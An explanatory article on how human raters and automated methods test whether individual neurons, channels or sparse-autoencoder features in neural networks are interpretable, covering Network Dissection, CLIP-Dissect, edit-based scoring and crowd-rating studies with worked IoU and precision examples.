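# How people and automated judges test whether single neurons or features in a neural network are interpretable

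## What is being tested when a unit is called interpretable

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. These are arranged in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The people who build a network choose the layers and the training procedure, but they do not choose what the numbers between input and output stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and one of their oldest methods is to take a single number from a single layer and look for what makes it go up. They may conclude that the number "detects dogs" or "fires on legal language". Such claims are easy to make, and researchers have since devised procedures for checking them, using either human judges or AI models in their place.

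### Units and activations

A unit is any single number inside a network that researchers can test on its own, and its activation is the value it takes on a particular input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit very broadly, as any function that takes the network's input and returns one number. In practice, researchers mostly test neurons, channels and sparse-autoencoder features.

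A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. In a language model, it has a separate activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as one item. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, slides the same small filter across the whole image, producing one activation at each location. Researchers treat the resulting grid of activations as one unit, called a channel.

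A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the original network. Its first half converts the layer's list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its second half is trained to rebuild the original list from the nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, so the unit being tested is part of the SAE, not the original network. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) expanded layers of image models tenfold, turning a layer of 768 numbers into 7,680 features, of which 38 are active on any one patch of an image. The rebuilt activations don't fully match the originals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which researchers replaced real activations in the language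 model GPT-4 with a version rebuilt from 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even if every SAE feature had a perfect label, part of what the network computes would remain unlabeled.

(The word "feature" is a nuisance in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things that go by the name, and many writers also use it for the property of the input that a unit responds to. "Property" is the safer word for that last sense.)

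Studying one unit at a time owes a good deal to neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the cat's visual cortex and sorted them by what they responded to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, describe the modern work as similar in spirit. They say the hope is that knowing what each unit responds to would let researchers trace how units combine into larger mechanisms. There is also a mathematical reason to study neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of neurons. Many layers apply a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, to each neuron separately, which sets individual neurons apart from other combinations. If a layer has no such step, one could mix its numbers together, reverse the mixing in the next layer, and have exactly the same model. Elhage, Hume and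 colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, conclude that in such layers it makes no sense to ask whether a single entry is interpretable.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may be active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons by representing each property as a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. The directions overlap a little, so the presence of one property also registers weakly as others, but this causes little confusion if the properties are rare and seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that had to represent five properties with two numbers. When the properties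 were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Each neuron then responds to several properties. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the directions. Superposition is established in toy networks but remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and polysemantic neurons can also form in a network that has neurons to spare.

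### Three meanings of "interpretable"

At first, researchers interpreted a unit by looking at its top examples, the images that activated it most, and deciding by eye what they had in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) cast early doubt on this method by showing that the top images for a random mixture of units looked just as coherent as those for a single unit. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that visual inspection can work like a Rorschach test. They called for hypotheses that an experiment could refute and, for methods meant to inform people, controlled experiments on people.

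"This unit is interpretable" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the unit matches a concept people already have a word for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) defines interpretability this way and compares the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled in advance. It can mean that a person who has studied the unit can predict when it will be active on new inputs. Forced-choice experiments measure this ability. Or it can mean that a person can describe what the unit responds to, and that other people working separately would describe it in much the same way.

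An image network might contain a unit that is active wherever one thing is partly hidden behind the straight edge of another. Its top examples include a cat's head above the back of a sofa, a sun half below the horizon and the front of a car sticking out past a wall. A set of labelled objects, materials and colours has no entry for this. The closest label may be "head", but it covers only a fraction of the active regions and also applies to heads in plain view, which don't activate the unit, so the unit fails the matching test. If people saw the top examples and were then asked whether a moon in an empty sky or a moon half behind a roof activates the unit more, most would probably pick the moon behind the roof. But if the same people were asked to write down what the unit responds to, their answers might be "animals peeking out", "sunrises", "horizontal lines" and "things in the way".

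So the verdict on the unit goes from uninterpretable to interpretable and back, though the network hasn't changed. Adding "partly hidden object" to the labelled set also raises the matching score. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it responds to an understandable concept missing from their set. Agreement between people doesn't show that their description is right, since ten people could all write "animals peeking out" and all be wrong about the sun. Colin and colleagues therefore score the written descriptions both for how similar they are to each other and for how well they fit the images.

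People can learn to recognize a group of images even when it fits no ImageNet category well. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) showed this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, using groups of images that neural networks had formed without human labels. The same test can be applied to a unit by using the images that activate it above some threshold as the group. They first measured how well each group matched ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a purity score that equals 1 when every image in the group has the same ImageNet label. Then they showed people ten images from the group and two new ones, and asked which of the two belonged. For groups from a method called SeLa with purity between 0.5 and 0.6, people were right 97.2% of the time. When a short written description replaced the ten images,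 they were right 94.3% of the time.

In the least pure SeLa groups, words worked better than pictures, 84.2% against 71.8%. Laina and colleagues observe that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can convey a group better than a few examples. For groups of the same purity from another method, MoCo, pictures worked better than words, 89.8% against 78.3%, so neither predicting nor describing is always harder.

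The two do tend to go together when comparing whole models. Across the six image models that Colin and colleagues tested, how well people could point to where a feature was active correlated at above 0.8 with both of their scores for descriptions. But six models is a small sample, and a single score per model can hide many units that pass one test and fail the other.

All three meanings concern what makes a unit active. They leave out the unit's effect on the network's output, which Sharkey and colleagues treat as the other half of a full description. A unit that is easy to label may have little effect on the output. Leavitt and Morcos review experiments in which researchers switched off units that respond selectively to one class of input. In some networks this did no more damage than switching off unselective units, while in others it did more.

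### The five parts of a test

Whichever meaning of "interpretable" a test addresses, its designers must decide which units to sample, what evidence about a unit to show the judge, what task to give the judge, and how to score the answer. They must also work out what score guessing would earn. Below are three experiments with human judges, described in these terms.

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Laina and colleagues | Colin and colleagues, pointing task |
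| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 84 random units per model | 10 image groups from each purity range | The 3 SAE features that matter most to the model's prediction, for each of 559 images |
| Evidence | 9 images that activate the unit most and 9 that activate it least | 10 images from the group, or a short description | A synthetic image, 9 top examples, and heatmaps of where the feature is active |
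| Task | Pick which of two new images activates the unit more | Pick which of two new images belongs to the group | Click where the feature is active in a new image |
| Score | Share correct | Share correct | Rank of the clicked spot on the image's heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.5, set at the heatmap's average value |

The average interpretability score in a study depends on how units are sampled. Zimmermann and colleagues draw a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. Colin and colleagues select features that the model relies on and exclude any that are active on more than a tenth of image patches. Both approaches are defensible, but a "typical unit" means something different in each study. Hand-picking units for a figure gives no estimate of the average.

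The difficulty of the test depends on the evidence and the task, and small changes to either matter a great deal. In the experiment by Laina and colleagues, people scored 98.8% on the purest SeLa groups when the wrong option was a random image from outside the group. When the wrong option came from the most similar other group, the score on those same groups fell to 72.2%. People had learned roughly what the groups contained, but not where their boundaries were. A written label can also fit the inputs it was written from and little else, so Oikarinen and colleagues insist on separate data for writing a label and for testing it.

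In a forced choice between two options, a person with no information would score 50% on average, but participants in real experiments usually have some information. Colin and colleagues reran the Zimmermann task, replacing the most activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored above 50%, with 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination, since participants could work out what the unit does not respond to and reject the query image that showed it. A score of 65% on such a task is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with 50% suggests, and how much weaker depends on the model.

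### Recall and precision

Testing a unit's label requires a scoring rule that involves some arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and 10 of those 100 show poodles. A unit labelled "dog" is active only on the 10 poodle photographs.

Recall and precision treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active. Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the label. All 10 activating photographs show dogs, so recall is 100%. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. Only 10 of the 100 dog photographs activate the unit, so precision is 10%. The label "dog" wrongly predicts activation for the other 90.

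A label can also be too narrow. If 4 of the 10 poodles are white, "white poodle" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. Only "poodle" gets 100% on both. Widening a label can never lower its recall, so "animal" or even "object" would have the same recall as "dog". The most common human check on a label is to show raters the top examples and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check measures only recall. Raters checking the label "dog" would see ten poodles, agree that each is a dog, and have no way to discover that the unit does not respond to spaniels.

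Some scores penalize both errors at once. Network Dissection uses intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the label and the activations by everything that either covers. If we count photographs, "dog" scores 10/100 and "white poodle" scores 4/10. In simulation scoring, a judge predicts the activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

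Recall, precision and IoU also require a cut-off for what counts as active, because activations usually vary in strength rather than being simply on or off. If the poodle unit were also weakly active on 10 photographs of sheep, a high cut-off would exclude the sheep and keep the recall of "dog" at 100%, while a low cut-off would include them and reduce recall to 50%.

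## Matching units to a set of labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in April 2017, dealt with the cut-off problem by counting the highest 0.5% of each unit's activations as active. Once people have labelled a set of images, nobody has to inspect the units one by one, so researchers can score every channel in a convolutional network and compare whole layers.

### Broden

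The labelled images come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. People had already outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel in most of these images. Texture and scene labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
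| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The total is 1,197 concepts. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words occur in more than one category. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than 10 images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

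### From activations to a label

For each unit, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Pool the activations from all images and all positions, and find the value that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between grid points. This is necessary because a grid in a late layer may be as coarse as 13 by 13.
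4. Mark every pixel above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
5. For each concept, compute the IoU between the mask and the concept's labelled region.

If M is the unit's mask on an image and L is the labelled region, the score is

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where both sums run over the images. Each pairing of a unit and a concept therefore gets a single IoU for the whole collection, not an average of scores for separate images. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept. A unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the one with the highest score. To summarize a layer, Bau and colleagues count how many different concepts have at least one detector, and call this the number of unique detectors.

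Suppose the collection had 1,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in all. A unit's mask would cover 0.5% of them, which is 50,000. If lamps cover 80,000 pixels and 20,000 of those are in the mask, the union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000, and the IoU is 20,000/110,000, or 0.18, far above the threshold of 0.04. An overlap of only 5,000 pixels would give an IoU of exactly 0.04 (5,000/125,000). A unit can therefore pass as a lamp detector with almost nine tenths of its active pixels outside lamps. This is still much better than chance, because lamps cover 0.8% of all pixels and a mask placed at random would include only about 400 lamp pixels.

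The fixed threshold also makes some concepts impossible to match. Suppose a unit is active only on sky, and sky covers 20% of the collection. The overlap is the whole mask, 50,000 pixels, but the union is all 2 million pixels of sky, so the IoU is 0.025, below the 0.04 needed to pass. In general, a mask covering 0.5% of pixels can't score above 0.5%/c for a larger concept that covers a share c, so no unit can match a concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of pixels can't be matched either, because it can't fill enough of the mask.

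These limits are approximate, because Bau and colleagues compute each score only on images with at least one label from the concept's category. If a unit is unusually active in those images, its mask may fill 1% of their area, which doubles the upper limit from 12.5% to 25%. Colours come close to the 12.5% limit, because the eleven colour names together cover every pixel, an average of about 9% each. Even a unit whose mask contained only an average colour would score about 0.055.

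In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) makes a common complaint about the method. He calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and points out that Bau and colleagues don't justify it. Even their best published examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, which Freiesleben takes to mean that the regions match "only to 30%". But a unit can have a low IoU because it is often active in the wrong places, or because it is active only in the right place but covers a small part of a large concept. IoU alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The complaint is fair for the lamp unit at 0.04 but not for the sky unit.

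Changing the 0.5% threshold can change a unit's label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. At looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. For example, one unit matches paintings and another matches horses at 0.5%, but the best label for both is "brown" when the threshold is loose enough. Both of the horse unit's labels are correct, because it is most active on horses and also somewhat active on brown things.

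The 0.04 threshold has less influence on comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors in each network but not the networks' ranking. The way detectors are counted matters more. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of last convolutional layers, ResNet had the most unique detectors and AlexNet the fewest, but VGG came first when they divided by the number of units in the layer. They acknowledge that the raw count may favour large networks. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors with almost no change in accuracy, although increasing it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Units that match the same concept count as one unique detector, and Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in ResNet match "airplane".

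### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. This network has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The human-written labels used in the comparison came from an earlier study, in which three raters looked at each unit's top image patches and wrote a short phrase. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the raters disagreed, and then asked other raters whether it was valid. Only units with a validated phrase counted as interpretable. For each of these units, raters then saw one phrase and 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Phrases from people and from Network Dissection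 appeared in random order, and raters weren't told which was which.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human phrases judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The automatic labels do best in conv5, where many units respond to objects, and worst in conv1, where most respond to colours and textures. Depth doesn't fully explain the difference, because within conv5 raters accepted 75% of the method's labels on object units and only 39% on texture units. They accepted 96% of human phrases for the same texture units, so Broden's 47 texture words were often inadequate for textures that people could describe well.

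The percentages in the bottom row leave out every unit that people had failed to describe. If we read 71% as a share of units, it is about 138 of the 194 interpretable units in conv5, or 54% of the whole layer. In conv1, the same calculation gives about 21 of 96 units. The phrases in the human row also had an advantage, since one group of raters had approved them before a second group judged them. Like any check on top examples, this one measures only recall.

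Some of the disagreements are hard to settle because the human phrase and the automatic label could each fit all 15 pictures. For one conv4 unit, the human phrase was "windows" and the automatic label was "chequered". For another, they were "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk".

### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether individual units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. The 2013 paper on random mixtures had suggested that any mixture would match equally well. Bau's team applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, replacing them with 256 mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the original units. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs need not change.

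Fully rotating the activations reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also froze the lower layers of the scene network and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the network could learn the task about equally well from either.

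If concepts were equally likely to line up with any direction, rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did. The drop is therefore good evidence that, in these networks, single units line up with Broden's concepts far more often than random mixtures do. Zhou and colleagues' pictures may also explain why researchers in 2013 saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, a mixture's top patches look very consistent, so anyone who looked only at those would miss that its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best original unit.

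But random mixtures are a weak comparison, because a random direction in 256 dimensions is very unlikely to fall near any particular direction that matters. The experiment doesn't show whether a carefully chosen mixture of, for example, three units would match a concept better than any single unit does. Superposition raises this possibility, and sparse autoencoders try to exploit it. A mixture with a low score can also still be meaningful. An equal mixture of a dog unit and a car unit would match neither "dog" nor "car" well, but it would be easy to describe.

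The experiment also suggests that a network doesn't need aligned units to perform well, since the rotated network works just as well. Bau and colleagues found something similar in ordinary training when they added batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, to AlexNet. The network had far fewer detectors than it did without batch normalization, but slightly higher accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%). They guess that batch normalization lets the network rotate its activations freely as it learns.

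### What a match leaves out

Broden has no label for some concepts a unit could detect, such as Zhou and colleagues' example, "the corner of a room". Its labels can also be too coarse. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools would overlap with only a small part of the region labelled "chair", so it might not count as a detector. The number of detectors is therefore a lower limit on how many units a person could make sense of, at least if the matches are sound.

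The method also ignores 99.5% of each unit's activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead divides the activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labels each range separately, with labels that can combine up to three concepts. For a scene network tested with hand-made masks, the average IoU was 0.070 in the strongest range and 0.219 in the weakest. In the weakest range, the search often falls back on a default label such as "building" when it finds no real match, and large regions overlap a good deal whatever they contain, so the higher score doesn't show that weak activations are more meaningful. IoU scores are hard to compare unless the masks are about the same size.

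Better masks still wouldn't show a unit's effect on the network's output, although a label like "airplane detector" suggests that the unit has a particular function. Freiesleben argues that a unit doesn't represent a concept unless removing or changing the unit alters how the network handles that concept. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study found that removing units had little effect on overall performance, while performance on the affected class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would probably make it only slightly worse at recognizing airplanes. This prediction is based on results for other units and could be wrong.

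### Doing without hand-made masks

Outlining concepts pixel by pixel is slow, and each new concept requires more outlining. In 2020, Bau and other researchers replaced the human outlines with the output of a segmentation model, a network that assigns a concept to every pixel. This let them use unlabelled images, but the segmentation model was trained on hand-labelled pixels and could identify only the concepts in its training set.

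*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not use masks. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, which converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase suits the image. The user supplies unlabelled images and a list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. The method also runs the images through the network under study and averages the unit's activations on each image into one number. It then labels the unit with the word whose scores across the images best match these averages.

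Everything depends on what "best match" means. Oikarinen and Weng tested four definitions on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answer is known because each output unit stands for one class. With the 1,000 class names as the word list and ImageNet images, cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers, found the right name for 15.9% of units. They suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred measure found the right name for 95.0%. In simplified form, it is

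log p(word | the unit's top images) − λ log p(word)

where p is a probability estimated from CLIP's scores. The first term rewards a word that fits the unit's top images, of which Oikarinen and Weng use 100. The second penalizes a word that also fits the top images of many other units in the layer. Without it, vague words would have an unfair advantage. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and was 1 in their experiments.

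CLIP-Dissect gave the right name for 58.05% of 267 scene-classifier output units whose correct names are in Broden, compared with 43.82% for Network Dissection, even though only Network Dissection had access to Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes to process five layers of ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

Output units are an easy case, however, because training forces each one to respond to one nameable thing. Oikarinen and Weng found that the label was a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Some of the rest may have no good one-word label, but CLIP-Dissect still gives them the best available word unless the user sets a minimum score. It also ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes small, local patterns harder to identify. And its labels can only be as good as CLIP, which may work poorly on some kinds of images,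 such as astronomical ones.

CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units, using a collection of images that contained no dogs or birds. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, because the IoU for a concept absent from the images is always zero. This means a CLIP-Dissect label can name something that appears in none of the images used to produce it, so checking the label requires new images.

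*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) feeds each label to an image generator and measures how strongly the resulting pictures activate the unit, compared with ordinary photographs. Its main score is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than an ordinary one, so a useless label should score about 0.5. Correct class names for output units scored 0.98 or 0.99. For units in the second-to-last layer of six models, CLIP-Dissect labels averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. Labels did worse in earlier layers, as Network Dissection's had in the crowd test. This may be partly because image generators struggle with abstract prompts such as "white objects".

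La Rosa and Gilpin returned to masks, but made them with a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. The user lists the concepts, the model assigns one to each pixel, and IoU is calculated as before. On 512 units of a scene network, the model's masks gave about the same scores as human masks. In the strongest of the five activation ranges, the average score was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones.

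The labels were less stable than the scores. In that same range, the labels from the two kinds of mask shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as one unit's label changing from "CD player" to "video player". In others the segmentation model made a mistake, such as labelling upright tanks as arcade machines. Often the word list had no entry for what the unit responded to, and the two searches returned different substitutes. One unit that seemed to respond to shop windows got the label "trade name" because the list had no word for a shop window. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, they appeared in the label and the IoU rose. An advantage of model-made masks is that adding a word takes seconds.

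A unit can score highly for a concept that is irrelevant to the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network that classifies bird species. They had no suitable human-made masks, so they first tried borrowing masks from a collection of everyday scenes. One unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, about eight times Network Dissection's threshold and as high as the best examples that Bau and colleagues published. Another matched "car" at 0.22. The first unit's activations overlapped with pool tables, but pool tables have nothing to do with telling birds apart. Presumably the unit responds to some colour or texture that pool tables share with things in the bird photographs. A hundred people rated how many of the concepts in such labels were relevant to the network's task, from 1 for none to 5 for all. The labels from borrowed masks averaged 1.51, and those from model-made masks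 with bird-related words averaged 4.30.

### Changing one thing in the picture

The pool table unit shows how a unit can overlap with a concept without tracking it. One can test whether a unit tracks a concept by changing only that concept and leaving everything else alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for SAE features in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used two image collections annotated by humans. CUB contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object.

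They start by matching features to attributes by image instead of by pixel. A feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. For each attribute, they look for the feature whose active images best match the images that have the attribute. They measure the match with F1, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two set sizes. F1 ranks matches in the same order as IoU. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 40 others. Its F1 is 120/200, or 0.6.

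An SAE may split one concept between several features, so Klotz and colleagues also build small teams. After choosing the first feature, they look for another that fits the images still uncovered, and they stop when the score no longer improves or the team has three members. If a second feature in the example covers 30 of the 40 missing images and adds 10 wrong ones, the team's F1 is 180/240, or 0.75. Their best results came from choosing features that are seldom active on images without the attribute, even if each one misses many images that have it. (In the terms used here, that means favouring recall. Klotz and colleagues call it precision, because they treat the feature as the prediction and the annotation as the truth.)

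With thousands of features, some will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE, whose features mean nothing, got steadily better matching scores as they made it larger, so they subtract the untrained score from the trained one. Network Dissection has a similar problem in reverse, because it matches each unit to the best of 1,197 concepts. The detectors that remained after rotation give some idea of how often a fairly arbitrary unit counts as a detector.

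The researchers next used an image generator to edit pictures. For the birds, it changed one attribute, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and was told to keep the bird, its pose and the background the same. This produced synCUB, a set of 2,933 image pairs. For the everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object, which produced the 2,534 pairs of synCOCO. Of the object-removal pairs that passed an automatic check, the researchers still rejected 36% on inspection, mostly because part of the object remained. They checked every pair in the final synCOCO by eye but only the suspicious ones in synCUB, and they estimate that roughly 10% of the unchecked bird pairs are faulty.

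A team of features should switch on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. Klotz and colleagues therefore score each pair +1 if the team for the added attribute switches on, 0 if nothing changes and −1 if it switches off. They average these scores over all pairs, then subtract the same average for the removed attribute to get the TAPAScore. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the everyday scenes, where nothing is added.

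TAPAScore was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, as it should be. Three other published measures failed this basic requirement on at least one of the collections, and one of them rated an untrained SAE above the trained ones. In every type of SAE, teams of features matched attributes better than single features did, but much worse than a simple classifier trained directly on the image model's activations. The activations therefore contained information about the attributes that the SAEs had only partly separated out.

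The most useful finding is that larger SAEs can have features that coincide more closely with the attributes in ordinary photographs but follow them less reliably when only the attribute changes. The SAEs had between 128 and 4,096 features. In TopK, a common type, matching on the bird photographs kept improving up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs built on CLIP, the two scores rose together on the bird photographs. On the everyday scenes, they were almost unrelated for teams of features and negatively related for single features. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size, although the decline was milder with DINOv2, and one type of SAE did best at large sizes in some of the tests.

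They also checked whether an edit changed features that should have stayed the same. Teams matched to unedited attributes changed state in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB, rates that Klotz and colleagues consider low. The 21% for birds seems rather high, although faulty edits may account for some of it.

One feature matched "sports ball", but its four most active images were all tennis scenes, and at least one had no visible ball. An edited picture with only the ball removed would expose a feature that responds to tennis scenes rather than to balls. The features chosen for "orange upperparts" were most active on birds with orange plumage, but on three of the four birds shown, the orange was on the underside. These features apparently respond to orange birds in general, which is an easily understood concept, but there is no annotation for simply "orange bird", so the match counts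 as poor.

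## Asking people to rate or name a unit from its top examples

In the most common test, researchers show people a unit's top examples and ask what they see. The main attraction is that people aren't limited to a list of annotations, so someone shown four orange birds can write "orange bird" even if the list has no such label. Some researchers ask people to write a label. Others supply a label and ask whether it fits, as in the crowd check of Network Dissection, or ask how clearly the examples have something in common. The procedure is simple and works for text as well as images, but the results depend heavily on which units people see, what they know about them and how they record their judgments.

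### Sixty thousand descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected human-written descriptions of units to train MILAN, a program that describes units automatically. They took about 20,000 units from seven image models, found the 15 images that activated each unit most, and highlighted the most active regions. For each unit, three Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a one-sentence description of the set of images, which produced about 60,000 descriptions.

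The researchers told workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, so a worker who saw no single theme could list several. Workers took about 30 seconds to write a description and earned 8 cents for each one. Before starting, they had to pass a short test by choosing the best caption for each of two hand-picked units.

Sometimes the three workers clearly saw the same thing. For one unit they wrote "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other". But for another they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three descriptions could be true of the same 15 pictures, but they lead to different predictions about new ones, since a garden hose, for example, fits only "long, thin objects".

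Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between workers with BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences by meaning and gives identical sentences a score of 1. The average score ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the model. These averages seem low, but it's hard to tell how much the workers disagreed, because differences in wording also lower the score.

On a scene-trained ResNet not used in MILAN's training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to the workers' descriptions (a score of 0.31) than the workers' were to each other (0.17). The higher score doesn't mean MILAN's descriptions were better, because generic wording probably raised it. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. A bland phrase such as "the edges of objects" is moderately similar to many other descriptions.

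### Which units people see, and what they know about them

Interpretability ratings can depend as much on which units are chosen as on the method that produced them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described SAE features from a language model and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. Features from circuits, the small groups of units that account for most of the model's behavior on a particular task, averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another.

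Even a random sample usually excludes some features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that two of its authors inspected 30 random features from each SAE, after removing "dead" features, which were never active in 100,000 inputs. Removing them is reasonable because they have no top examples to show, but any percentage then describes only the features that remain. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a small language model. Before analysing it, they set aside 168 features that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million. If 80% of the remaining 3,636 had clear labels, that would be only 71% of the whole SAE.

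When researchers compare a new method with an old one, raters who know which is which may favour the new one. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) guarded against this by showing raters the features in random order, without revealing which type of sparse autoencoder or which layer each came from. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven judged 192 from another, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. A bug forced the researchers to run one group of features separately, so the raters knew which part of the model those features came from.

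People who work on interpretability may well have a general eagerness to find patterns, which blinding doesn't remove. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge, who each spent about two hours rating features and neurons. Outsiders have less stake in the result, but they can miss patterns that an expert would notice. For example, someone who has never programmed might see gibberish where a programmer would recognize a common way of encoding files as text.

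### Scales and rubrics

Ratings of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" are quick to give but coarse. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters used them to judge features from 81 SAEs of three types, and the three types received similar ratings. That rules out a large difference in how interpretable the features looked, but a small one could easily go undetected with only three categories.

The Anthropic researchers used a more detailed rubric to compare SAE features with neurons. The rater first interpreted the unit, then awarded points.

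| What the rater judged | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
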